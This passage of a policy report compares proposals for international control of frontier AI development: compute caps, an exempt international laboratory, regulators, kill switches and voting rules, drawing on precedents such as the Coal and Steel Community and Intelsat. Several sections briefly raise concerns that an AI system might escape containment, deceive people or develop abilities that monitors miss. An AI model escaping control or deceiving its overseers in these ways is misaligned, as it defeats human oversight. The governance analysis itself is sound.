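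A footnote describes a version with two limits. A run above the lower "Frontier Threshold" would face closer monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits by the country where it took place. Members would prohibit runs above the higher "Horizon Threshold" by default. The 10^24 figure fits the Horizon Threshold, and the paper gives no figure for the lower one. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a draft published the following month, sets a similar pair of limits at 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP.

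The laboratory would stand in a neutral country such as Singapore, which the authors chose for its technical expertise, stability and good relations with both the United States and China. Its sensitive machines would have no connection to the internet. Scientists would work in separate compartments and accept background checks, lifestyle monitoring, secrecy agreements backed by prison, and a ban on similar work after they left. The authors cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that such secrecy can last, although Klaus Fuchs, one of the project's physicists, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design in 1945.

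Applicants would need enough expertise, no serious conflict of interest and a security clearance, and selection would also aim to balance nationalities. The authors admit that recruiting widely makes secrets harder to keep. They would invite as many countries as possible to join the ban but let only some take part in the most advanced research. A country could therefore give up its right to train large models without having anyone inside the one laboratory still allowed to train them.

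In return, each member state would get a share of the results. MAGIC would check each result for danger before releasing it, even to researchers in member states. The first releases would probably come from narrow scientific systems, such as successors to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Sharing a medical discovery with one more country costs almost nothing. General-purpose systems would come later, if MAGIC judged them safe enough. The authors expect these to automate a large fraction of economic work and want members to share the gains "equitably", but they propose no formula. Members could divide the gains by population, financial contribution or need, and with so much money involved, that choice would be one of the hardest parts of the treaty to negotiate.

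In some versions MAGIC would also run a "compute bank", a central pool of computing power that outside researchers could use remotely for interpretability, safety proofs and work on how to give AI human values. MAGIC would monitor how much they used and for what. The idea appears in one footnote, which doesn't specify who could apply or whether the 10^24 limit would bind them. Since MAGIC's sensitive machines would be offline, the bank would presumably be a separate cluster, so outsiders could use it to study older public models but not the models MAGIC was building.

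Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress than one. As a fallback, they propose a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. A network would have more sites to guard, and someone would have to decide which laboratory got the most chips. The laboratories might also start a milder race among themselves.

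### How 10^24 FLOP compares with real training runs

The largest training runs already exceeded the proposed limit in 2023. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a set of recommendations for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, described 10^24 FLOP as "around the size of ChatGPT". The table shows how long 1,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would take to complete training runs of various sizes.

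| Training run or limit | FLOP | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit in Miotti's draft treaty | 10^21 | 42 minutes |
| MAGIC's suggested limit | 10^24 | 29 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 months |
| EU threshold for extra duties | 10^25 | 9½ months |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10^25 | 19 months |
| Hypothetical model with a trillion weights | 9 × 10^25 | 7 years |

Epoch AI estimated the figure for GPT-4, since OpenAI has never published one. The DeepSeek figure comes from applying the rule of thumb introduced earlier to the 37 billion weights the model uses for each token and its 14.8 trillion tokens of training text.

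Companies now seldom reveal the size of their largest training runs. If those runs kept growing about fourfold a year after GPT-4, the biggest of late 2026 would be a few times 10^27 FLOP, or thousands of times MAGIC's limit. The order of magnitude of this extrapolation is plausible, given that *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay later revised, proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP, more than any system had used when the text was written.

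Today 10^24 FLOP would be a much stricter limit for the industry than it would have been in 2023, and harder to police. A run of that size needs about 700,000 H100-hours, which would cost $1.4 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Many start-ups and university groups could afford that, so inspectors would have to watch more than the 30 or so organisations they would have watched in 2023.

The limit would also allow more capable models now than it would have in 2023. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released in 2025, is better than the original GPT-4 at mathematics and programming, yet by the same rule of thumb its main training took only about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Its developers used larger models to help train it, and this figure excludes the compute used to make those models. A company outside MAGIC could likewise use existing models to train a more capable model within the limit.

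Hausenloy and colleagues foresaw part of this and would lower the limit as methods improved. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, MAGIC would have to cut the limit to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP within four years to keep that ability out of private hands. Sixty H100s can do that much computation in a month. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a compute limit could eventually become unworkable. They also promise that the ban would leave most AI development alone, including medical imaging and fraud detection, but this promise becomes harder to keep each time the limit falls.

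### The decisions left open

The MAGIC paper acknowledges that it does not address whether governments would agree to the consortium, or which laws would enforce the ban. In its scenario, the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI would impose national bans first and later turn them into a treaty. Leaving out the politics is fair in a sketch of only a few pages, but the paper also leaves out most of the rules for how the institution would be governed.

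The Multinational AGI Consortium proposal does not include a voting rule, and any rule would be contentious. With one vote per country, states that gave up very little could outvote the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute and would give up the most. If votes were proportional to compute, the United States could run the project alone. A compromise between these rules might work, but the paper does not discuss one.

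The paper does not name a board, director or committee that would approve projects. It says that MAGIC would set the pace of research, lower the limit and stop if a model is not safe, but it does not specify who within MAGIC would have the authority to make these decisions. For example, it does not say who would decide if two groups inside the laboratory wanted the same chips, one to build a medical model and the other to repeat a failed safety experiment. The only criterion it offers is a general preference for safety.

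The monopoly makes this gap more serious. A scientist whose programme was turned down by the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory could take the idea to a company or a foreign university, but if MAGIC turned down a run above the limit, no other laboratory in a member state could lawfully do it. One mistaken refusal could end a line of research in most of the world, and the paper proposes no appeal process. A mistaken approval would also be harder to catch, because no outside group would have a comparable model to check MAGIC's results against.

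### What the authors proposed next

In *Taking control*, published the same month, Miotti proposed that MAGIC set and revise both thresholds and certify the national regulators that would supervise training runs between them. Developers in that range would have to provide evidence that their systems were safe. Regulators would also maintain a "kill switch", a procedure for halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use, and would hold regular drills. In one example, the government and OpenAI would take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

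*Taking control* also comes closest to setting a rule for approving MAGIC's own work. The laboratory could develop powerful systems once its researchers and "world leaders" had compelling evidence that it could do so safely. This would at least require agreement from someone outside the laboratory, but Miotti did not specify which leaders, or whether a single one could block the decision. Under the paper's timetable, most major AI powers would have signed a treaty within a year of the summit, but none did.

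Miotti's draft treaty lacks the MAGIC paper's central feature, an exempt laboratory. Every member state would have to prohibit developing, possessing or using systems above 10^24 FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. That would make it illegal to run a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-V3. A separate clause bans AGI of any size. It defines AGI as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks, which today's best models arguably already do.

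The draft gives members a little more procedure. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, and would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, but the articles on meetings and disputes include no voting rule. States would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves, the problem Baruch tried to avoid in 1946. The draft also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers now do most of the arithmetic in large training runs at 16 bits or fewer, so a company could argue that hardly any of its run counted.

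Members would also promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency. It would verify compliance, adjust the thresholds and study how to control very powerful AI, and it could lift the ban if it acquired "compelling evidence" that it could build AGI safely. The agency would therefore decide for itself whether the evidence was good enough to let it build AGI. *Taking control* at least gave political leaders a part in that decision.

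A year later, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) gave the ban priority over the laboratory. In the first of the plan's three phases, countries would immediately adopt laws meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, for 20 years. They would license models above certain sizes and forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems. In the second, international institutions would keep states from breaking the ban out of rivalry. One of these institutions is GUARD, a joint research body that takes over much of MAGIC's role. Humanity would wait until the third phase to lay the scientific foundations for transformative AI under human control.

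The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* explains this order clearly, but it does not cover how GUARD's members would vote or who would approve its projects, so it leaves the 2023 questions unanswered. One reader suggested that GUARD could earn money as companies do, by selling shares and subscriptions, which might win the industry's support. Doing so would also bring back some of the commercial pressure that a monopoly is supposed to remove.

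Miotti now leads Control AI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti argued for a global ban on AI systems that can outsmart and overpower humans. This emphasis differs greatly from that of the 2023 paper, which gave its aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship".

Other groups have since written down some of the rules that MAGIC lacked. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, would also ban training above 10^24 FLOP, but it aims to halt dangerous development until it can proceed safely. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would set budgets and policies by unanimous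 consensus and appoint the head of a technical body. Requiring unanimity would let either country stop the other from loosening the limits, but it could also paralyse the council, which has to approve inspections at short notice as well as budgets.

### Would an exempt laboratory be any safer?

The main objection to MAGIC is that if nobody knows how to build AGI safely, which is the reason for the ban, an international laboratory does not know either. A system that escapes its control is as dangerous as one that escapes from a company. Guards and fences protect the model from thieves, but these defences may not contain a system cleverer than the people who designed them.

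The objection can also be put as a dilemma about the limit. If the limit is low enough that crossing it is safe, governments will want to cross it for their own medical or military projects and will ask why only MAGIC may do so. If crossing it might be catastrophic, MAGIC should not cross it either. A total ban is also easier to defend in public than a ban that exempts the body administering it.

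Miotti and MIRI both give evidence for the premise. *Taking control* states that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes making AI systems' goals compatible with human survival as "something the field does not know how to do".

MAGIC answers that the laboratory would begin with systems about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build provably safe versions. If it succeeded, it would move slowly to more capable systems; otherwise it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. As long as nobody can prove safety, a laboratory that followed this rule would do roughly what the objectors want, which is to study existing models and build nothing more capable.

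This answers much of the objection. MAGIC would know no more than a company about what a given run might produce, but it would start fewer runs, take smaller steps and have no competitor to beat. That should lower the total risk even if nobody's understanding improves. So if the exempt laboratory really stops, the claim that it is just as dangerous as any other is too strong.

*Taking control* does not specify who would decide whether a proof of safety is good enough. If the laboratory's own scientists decided, they would be judging years of their own work, and rejecting the proof would halt their careers along with the project. The member states might be no stricter, since they would have been promised cures and economic growth. Both groups would also lack a settled standard. The paper gives some examples of what a proof might show, such as that a system cannot deceive people on its own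 initiative, or that breaking its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. It also cites the numerical risk limits that regulators set for nuclear reactors. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's valves and pumps will fail, but nobody has comparable failure rates for an AI system more capable than any built before.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with the argument for creating MAGIC. If dangerous abilities can appear quickly during training, they can appear during MAGIC's next cautious step, before anyone has evidence that it should stop. Constant monitoring would help only if the monitors recognised the ability in time. Hausenloy and colleagues note that some abilities of current models became evident only after millions of people had used the models. An isolated laboratory would have no such users, so it might know less about its models than a company knows about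 its own.

Two later documents suggest fixes. One of them, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), would have a board approve red lines on how much authority AI systems may have when they conduct research themselves, and would tighten oversight as the systems speed up that research. This would make a specific body inside the project responsible for setting limits. It would also address a danger that a cap on training compute misses, since a trained model can do research without another large training run.

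The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, deals with the exemption more directly. It suggests a tier of very high-risk AI that only a joint international laboratory could develop, and a higher tier of extreme-risk AI that nobody, including that laboratory, could develop until sufficient safety measures existed. A council would take the main political decisions, a separate agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudication mechanism would settle disputes. Whether the laboratory could build a proposed system would then depend on the system's tier, and its scientists would have a strong incentive to argue for the lower one.

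## Merging frontier development under a separate regulator or a joint compute authority

The MAGIC proposal does not specify who could forbid the laboratory to start a training run. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, also wants the largest runs to take place in one project, but would require that project to get a regulator's permission. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions that governments might build over years or decades. Belfield borrows most of the design from nuclear energy, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects power stations and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts trade in nuclear material.

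### Belfield's four institutions

Each country with frontier developers would begin with its own licensing system. Belfield would require developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 FLOP, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do in a month. Governments would later require a risk assessment and eventually a permit, like those already required for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it covers only a few systems at a time, whereas MAGIC's limit would fall as methods improved. Under a rising threshold, a company could eventually train a model without a permit, even though an equally capable model had needed one a few years earlier.

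An International AI Agency would write common standards, check that countries and companies followed them, and spread access to the technology. It could grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, which test models for governments. Belfield does not expect it to inspect data centres soon, because the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its standard inspection agreement.

A Secure Chips Agreement would pressure countries to meet the agency's standards. Its members would refuse to export large numbers of advanced chips to any state whose licensing system the agency had not certified. Belfield thinks a registry of such chips could start with reports from only six companies. A state could not easily get around the rule by stockpiling, because chips become outdated within a few years.

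A US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership would develop frontier models. The United States, allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and the leading Western companies would order the next generation of chips in advance, put them in a cluster in the United States and train one frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster. By 2030 the largest training run might need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, comparable to Stanford HAI's estimate of the current world total.

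In a later phase, chipmakers would sell their newest products to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively for a set period. Belfield stresses that this would not ban private frontier training, since companies could still train any model on the previous generation of chips once the partnership had finished with them. The effect would still be close to a monopoly, and Belfield acknowledges that the number of Western frontier projects might fall from about four to one.

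Belfield compares this partnership with a purely private project and a purely American one on seven criteria, and ranks it best on five, including safety and legitimacy. It comes second to the American project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgements, and the one for safety depends partly on the assumption that several governments together will make better decisions than one.

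Belfield considers making decisions by unanimity, by one vote per country, or by votes weighted by funding, as at the World Bank. He worries that each could produce gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. He thinks it more likely that the US government would be "the primary decision-maker" and would notify or consult its partner countries, which might not have a vote but could object or leave. His closest analogy is the F-35 fighter, whose foreign partners joined in three tiers. A partner's tier affected how much technology it received, which contracts it could bid for and when it got its aircraft.

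### A run from proposal to release

The stages Belfield describes fit together in a fairly clear order, though he does not follow a single training run through all four institutions. Suppose the partnership already exists and its engineers want to train a model with 10^28 FLOP.

1. The US government consults the allies and companies, then decides whether to go ahead with the run.
2. The partnership sends the American regulator a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. It covers the abilities the model might have, the protection of its weights and the plans for testing it. Independent assessors may comment.
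3. The regulator grants or refuses permission. If it cannot satisfy itself that the risks are low enough, the run should not start.
4. During the run, evaluators test the unfinished model and auditors look for undeclared work. They might send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with a run that nobody reported, though the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.
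5. The regulator decides whether the finished model is safe enough to release, and can demand more tests or safeguards.
6. The partnership either keeps the weights and lets users send questions to the model, or transfers copies to licensed bodies in member countries. The International AI Agency would watch over those transfers, much as the IAEA watches over enriched uranium.

Belfield gives the agency no role in the third step. It would help write the standards that the regulator applies and could audit the partnership, but it would have no right to forbid a particular run. If the regulator approved a run that the agency's experts thought reckless, they could object and perhaps question the country's certificate.

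### What separating builder from inspector would prevent

Any organisation that inspects what it builds, as MAGIC's scientists would, has reasons to overlook its own faults. The US Atomic Energy Commission had this problem because it both promoted and licensed nuclear reactors, until critics persuaded Congress to split it in 1974. Under Belfield's plan, different people would write and judge the safety case, and a separate auditor could discover a training run that the partnership had tried to hide.

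The regulator and the project would be less separate than they appear, because the regulator would be American and the American government would make the project's main decisions. A president who wanted the training run to go ahead could replace the head of the regulator or exempt the project on security grounds. The nuclear precedent is also discouraging, because the commission that took over licensing in 1975 oversees commercial power stations but not the reactors in the Navy's submarines.

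American rules on AI have also been easy to reverse. Belfield built on a Biden administration executive order that told companies to test their models and share the results before release. President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. By May 2026, amid alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, officials were again discussing a government review of new models. A regulator created by an act of Congress would last longer than an executive order, and Belfield calls for oversight by Congress and the courts.

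The International AI Agency would also have little leverage over the partnership. Its main sanction, cutting off advanced chips, would be a serious threat to a country that imports them. But using it against the United States would require the Netherlands to stop supplying chip-making machines and Taiwan, which relies on American protection, to stop supplying chips. Belfield discusses a rival allied project that would use the same leverage, and doubts that the East Asian allies could risk it. The agency would probably also begin without China, so most of its members would be governments that owned the partnership. Like the IAEA, it would have a duty to promote the technology as well as inspect it.

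The national regulator could therefore refuse the joint project if its government let it, while the international agency could in practice punish only outsiders. In Belfield's final phase, adversaries, above all China, would stay out of the partnership but might gain the right to verify its activities, under an agreement like those that let Washington and Moscow inspect each other's missiles. Because their interests differ from the partnership's, Chinese inspectors would have every reason to report an undeclared training run, but they would have no power over the licensing of declared runs.

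### Brundage's "CERN for AI"

Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, would also merge the leading efforts but proposes no outside regulator. Brundage wants to put the most capable AI in one civilian project while spreading power over it among many people. The project could run some training across several sites. It would start with a few companies and countries, led by the United States, and eventually admit everyone. Brundage thinks the question of China's membership "can't be postponed for too long".

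The work would proceed in four overlapping stages.

Security comes first. Companies and governments would develop chips and data centres that could resist the most capable state hackers. The companies might use the same building, sharing guards and a power supply but keeping their own chips. The National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, might test the defences by regularly attacking them.

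In the second stage, the companies would work together on safety by searching one another's models for faults, letting outside scientists study the best systems under secure conditions, and combining their safety policies into a single plan for building more powerful models. Governments and the public would help decide how much risk to accept. Brundage asks, for example, whether it would be reasonable to accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of ability.

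The members would pool their chips, engineers and trade secrets only once the project was secure. They would then build AI well beyond human intelligence, with tests at agreed milestones. In the last stage they would spread the benefits by answering queries from around the world, placing weaker copies in secure data centres elsewhere and perhaps publishing some weights. Brundage defends this order by arguing that pooling capabilities before the project was secure would mostly help thieves.

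Brundage thinks companies might join because the alternative could be worse for them. If the public came to see the industry as reckless, governments might regulate it heavily or nationalise it. A joint project would also buy many chips, and its leaders would gain prestige. Some people in the companies might think joining is right. To reduce the risk of going first, one company could commit 1% of its compute, another could match it, and the first could then move to 3%. Companies could also sign contracts that take effect only once enough others have signed.

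At least one laboratory head has expressed interest on similar terms. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing to join. He replied "I think so" and spoke of an old hope that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). His answer depended heavily on the interviewer's condition, which a contract could meet by binding nobody until enough rivals sign.

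Gradual commitments suit compute better than secrets, because a company that lends 3% of its chips can ask for them back but cannot take back a training method its competitors have learned. Brundage would limit who learns which secrets, mainly to stop leaks, but worries that too much secrecy would make the project hard for outsiders to trust. He also leaves open who could sell what the project invents, which a company's lawyers would want settled before it contributed anything important.

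Brundage's account of how the project would make decisions is also unfinished. The higher the stakes, the more people would have to agree, and the public would have a say in the rules for the AI's behaviour. Randomly chosen people might make some decisions, since a country with a secret AI programme could otherwise use its vote to slow the project down and catch up. Such a panel would have less to gain from a dangerous run than any government or company. But it would depend on the project's staff to explain what the run might do, which is one reason he strongly emphasises whistleblowers and clear rules about who may know what.

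Any right to refuse a run would therefore belong to people with a formal role inside the project, but Brundage does not settle who they would be or how they would vote. The project would have even less power over outsiders. Competing with it "may or may not be illegal", depending on how many countries had joined. In the early years, its members would monitor rivals through ordinary intelligence work and rely on having more chips and better researchers.

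Brundage acknowledges that the project could become a slow bureaucracy, or concentrate power if its members designed it badly, and that it might need special permission under competition law. He does not know what to do about military AI, concedes that the plan could fail as the Baruch Plan did, and is not sure that it is the right plan overall. He blames the lack of political support mainly on the lack of detail. While writing the proposal, he was considering an organisation to work on that problem and on ways for sceptical outsiders to verify that an AI system is safe. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI promotes outside auditing of AI companies, which would be useful whether or not they ever merge.

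### A compute authority and the threat of sabotage

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal aimed especially at France, Britain and the EU, would give control of most of the world's frontier compute to one international body, the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. This body would gather the compute, for both training and running models, into a few closely monitored facilities. AI research above a compute threshold could take place only there, and the threshold would fall as methods improved.

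The strategy builds on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an idea from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Under that idea, a state that feared a rival's AI project would threaten to sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with missiles. The threat would discourage all states from racing for dominance. The newer strategy adds a shared institution and would give small states some of the same power to stop a project.

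The authority could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safe and building defences against its misuse. It would monitor everything the models did in the outside world. As the situation became more stable, states would regain control of part of the compute, under quotas that accounted for population and need. They could use it to run the authority's models for approved purposes. A country that misused the models would lose access to the best ones, then to all advanced models, and in the worst cases to compute in general.

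All this would require an executive able to act quickly against the wishes of powerful governments. The strategy cites the European Coal and Steel Community as a precedent.

### What the High Authority could and could not do

In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries agreed to put their coal and steel industries under common rules, partly to make another war between them less likely. The executive was a nine-member High Authority, with Jean Monnet as its first president. Under the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), governments chose eight members and those eight chose the ninth. No more than two could come from the same country. Members served six-year terms, could not take instructions from any government, and could not hold an interest in a coal or steel business until three years after they left.

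Five of the High Authority's nine members could pass a decision. Its decisions bound companies directly, without any further act by their governments, according to a report to PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, soon after the High Authority took office in August 1952. The High Authority could also charge a levy on coal and steel production, normally up to 1%, so a government could not easily cut off its funding.

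Other bodies limited the High Authority's power. An Assembly drawn from the national parliaments could vote by a two-thirds majority to force all nine members of the High Authority to resign. A Council of ministers had to agree to certain measures. Companies and governments could ask a Court to annul a decision that broke the treaty or abused the High Authority's powers, but the decision stayed in force during the appeal unless the Court suspended it.

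Applied to compute, these rules would let five independent officials approve or refuse a training run, provided they gave their reasons. A research group whose run was refused could go to court. Judges could overturn a refusal that broke the rules, but would normally have to accept the executive's assessment of the facts. That would answer the complaint that MAGIC allowed no appeal, though a court would probably be the wrong place to show that a run was safe.

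The parallel is weaker when it comes to project approval. The High Authority could require a company to submit its investment plans in advance and could publish an opinion on them, but if the opinion was unfavourable, the company could still go ahead with its own money. In a serious shortage, the Community could ration coal and steel among its members, but each government largely decided how to use its own quota. Neither power extended to deciding what a steelworks could make, which is roughly the kind of decision a compute authority would have to make every week.

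The High Authority also did not own the mines or the steelworks. Companies ran them, and officials in Luxembourg supervised the companies. The compute authority would control the data centres, develop the models and police everyone else, so it would not separate the builder from the inspector as the High Authority's arrangement did.

Another problem is that copying the Council's voting rule would give the United States a veto. When the High Authority needed the Council's agreement, it normally had to win a majority of states that included at least one producing 20% of the Community's coal and steel by value. In 1951 this protected the biggest producers, France and West Germany. If the same rule applied to compute, the United States, with about 72% of the world's total by Epoch AI's estimate, would be the only country above the 20% threshold.

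### Stopping the authority

The strategy compensates by giving member states a strong right to stop the authority's work. A large minority of them could impose a pause even if the executive objected, and a similar minority could switch off computers remotely. The strategy suggests about 30% as an illustration, so in an organisation of 50 states with one vote each, 15 could halt a run on the authority's own machines without the host country's agreement. Among the designs that merge frontier development, this one gives those outside the project's management the clearest power to block the project itself.

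However, the power to stop work applies only after a project has been approved. The strategy does not say whether the executive, the member states or a technical panel would choose between a drug-discovery model and a cyber-defence model. Fifteen governments that disliked the choice could stop the work, but could not replace it with another project. They could also threaten a shutdown to win a larger quota. Requiring a higher percentage for a shutdown would reduce that danger, but would also make a reckless run harder to stop.

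If the switches failed, states with the means could bomb the data centres, which the authority would place far from cities for that reason. According to the strategy, such an attack need not lead to nuclear war, since Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without a nuclear reply. But Ukraine was already at war with Russia, whereas a French missile aimed at a data centre in Texas would start a conflict between two nuclear powers. An American president who expected France to hold back would have little reason to fear the threat.

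The same threats are meant to bring in reluctant countries. France and Britain would announce, in deliberately vague terms, that they might act against anyone who developed AI past certain points outside a cooperative framework. The author is unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

The Coal and Steel Community is also evidence that states can move fast. Its institutions started work about 27 months after Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed it in May 1950. But the world's compute would increase about fifteenfold in that time if it kept growing 3.3-fold a year, and France had to win over only five other governments, all in western Europe. If the world fails to create the authority before AI can do much of its own research, the strategy's fallback is a US-led alliance of democracies with one large frontier project, similar to the partnership that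 Belfield described.

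## A joint venture owned by states: Intelsat and its proposed AGI version

America's partners might have no vote under Belfield's plan, but Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would give them both shares and votes. It includes a draft treaty in plain English, and is one of the few proposals with voting rules specific enough to check by calculation. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote it, calls the institution "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He thinks the specifics are almost certainly wrong and does not plan to take the research further, but he wrote them down in case a sudden change in political sentiment leads governments to set up such a project in a hurry.

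Intelsat is a useful precedent because governments shared a technology they considered strategic and got the satellite system they had paid for. The members signed their first agreements in August 1964, launched a satellite the following April and reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The United States held most of the votes during those years but needed some allied support for the biggest decisions.

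### Why the United States shared its satellites

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar, traces Intelsat to the space race. In April 1961 Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and two days later President Kennedy asked aides how the United States could win. They proposed a Moon landing and a global satellite network. The Americans were behind in crewed flight but well ahead in communications satellites.

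The government also wanted to stop a private company from building a satellite system first. AT&T, which carried almost all American international calls, told regulators in 1960 that it planned to build one. Its satellites would have moved across the sky, so the system would have needed many of them, along with expensive ground stations to track them. AT&T also had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The government preferred satellites that stay above a fixed point on the equator. Poor countries could use these with simpler equipment, which suited a government competing with the Soviet Union for their loyalty.

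In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company under partial government influence, and told it to build a global satellite system with other nations. Telephone companies owned half of COMSAT, and public shareholders owned the other half. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors. The US government had not consulted its allies before committing to an international system, and had no serious plan for how one would work.

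European governments considered threatening to build a rival but realised they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a group instead. When Abram Chayes, the US State Department's legal adviser, suggested separate bilateral talks, they replied that they were "determined to negotiate in common", according to the notes to the *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*. The Americans insisted on bringing in Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight. They also explained to Soviet officials why the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the "main influence" in the early years, according to the department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*.

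### How the votes worked from 1964

Each member had a quota that set its share of costs and ownership and its votes on the governing committee. The negotiators based the quotas on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American share because calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam were included.

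Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1%, which appears to be a mistake. The treaty allowed later members to take up to 17% of the total, with everyone else's quota shrinking in proportion. That could have reduced a 60.1% share to 49.9%, below the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% that Forethought also gives. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the American quota as 61.0%. With that figure, the nineteen quotas add up to exactly 100%, and the maximum reduction leaves the United States with 50.6%.

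The United States could therefore pass any ordinary decision alone, and nobody else could pass one without it. But fourteen kinds of decision needed the American votes plus at least 12.5 more. They included the type of satellite, the main categories of the budget, large contracts, launches, charges to users and the fee paid to COMSAT. The requirement fell to 8.5 extra votes if the committee could not agree within sixty days on the choice of satellite for global coverage, or on the budgets, contracts or launches needed to get the first system running.

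If the United States had wanted to sign a launch contract in 1964 and every European member had objected, the Europeans could have delayed it for sixty days but not blocked it. The United States had 61 votes, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0, for a total of 69.5, four short of the 73.5 required. Support from any one of Britain (8.4 votes), France (6.1) or West Germany (6.1) would have been enough to approve the contract. Without that support, the requirement would have dropped after sixty days to 69.5, exactly the number of votes the four non-European members held.

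Dilution weakened this arrangement slightly. Once new members had taken their full 17%, Canada, Australia and Japan would have had only about 7.1 votes between them, so the United States would have needed at least one more supporter, which it could have sought among the new members. In practice the committee settled most matters unanimously, and the blocs' voting strength mainly influenced what members were willing to propose.

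COMSAT, the American company that cast the US votes, also managed the system. It prepared the programmes and budgets, recommended the type of satellite, chose the contractors and operated the satellites in orbit. Only contracts above $500,000 needed the committee's approval. COMSAT had already ordered the first satellite, Early Bird, before the agreements were made and the allies invested.

In return, members were to have free use, within the joint system, of inventions that came directly out of Intelsat's contracts. When competing bids were about equal, the committee and COMSAT were supposed to spread the work among members roughly in line with their quotas. The treaty also limited each member's financial risk. It put the cost of the system at $200 million, and no member had to contribute to costs above that amount.

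### Who got satellite time

Governments that pool computers have to decide who may use them, as Intelsat did for its satellites. When a national telephone body applied to connect a ground station, the committee considered technical matters such as the station's equipment and effect on the rest of the system. It then gave the applicant as much of the requested capacity as was feasible and charged everyone the same rate per unit.

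Nobody at Intelsat had to judge whether one telephone call was more valuable than another, or whether a call was dangerous. A pool of AI chips would be harder to share without such judgments. Demand would almost certainly exceed supply, and members would want to know the purpose of each training run. Prices could settle some of the competition between users, but someone would still have to judge whether a run was safe.

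The permanent agreement of 1971 came closer to requiring project approval. Under the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), a member that wanted to use the satellites for a specialised purpose, such as weather observation or space research, needed permission at the planning stage. The use could not be military or harm the ordinary telephone service, and two-thirds of those voting in an Assembly of all member countries had to approve it. Each country had one vote, so members did not weight votes by money or use when deciding what the satellites were for, as opposed to how to run them.

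### What changed in 1973, and how the monopoly ended

The 1964 treaty was temporary and required members to begin negotiating a permanent one within a few years. Europeans accepted a weak position in it partly because they expected the American lead to shrink. The talks began in 1969 and produced a text based on a compromise from Japan and Australia. The new terms took effect in February 1973. They ended COMSAT's control over management after a six-year transition and capped any member's votes on the new Board of Governors at 40%.

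The Board could pass an important decision if at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes agreed, or if all but three governors agreed, however few votes they had. The United States, with 40% of the votes, could still block any decision under the first rule. But under the second, seventeen governors on a board of twenty could overrule the United States and two allies. The United States therefore needed three allies to be sure of blocking an important decision, although it had previously been able to pass ordinary decisions alone.

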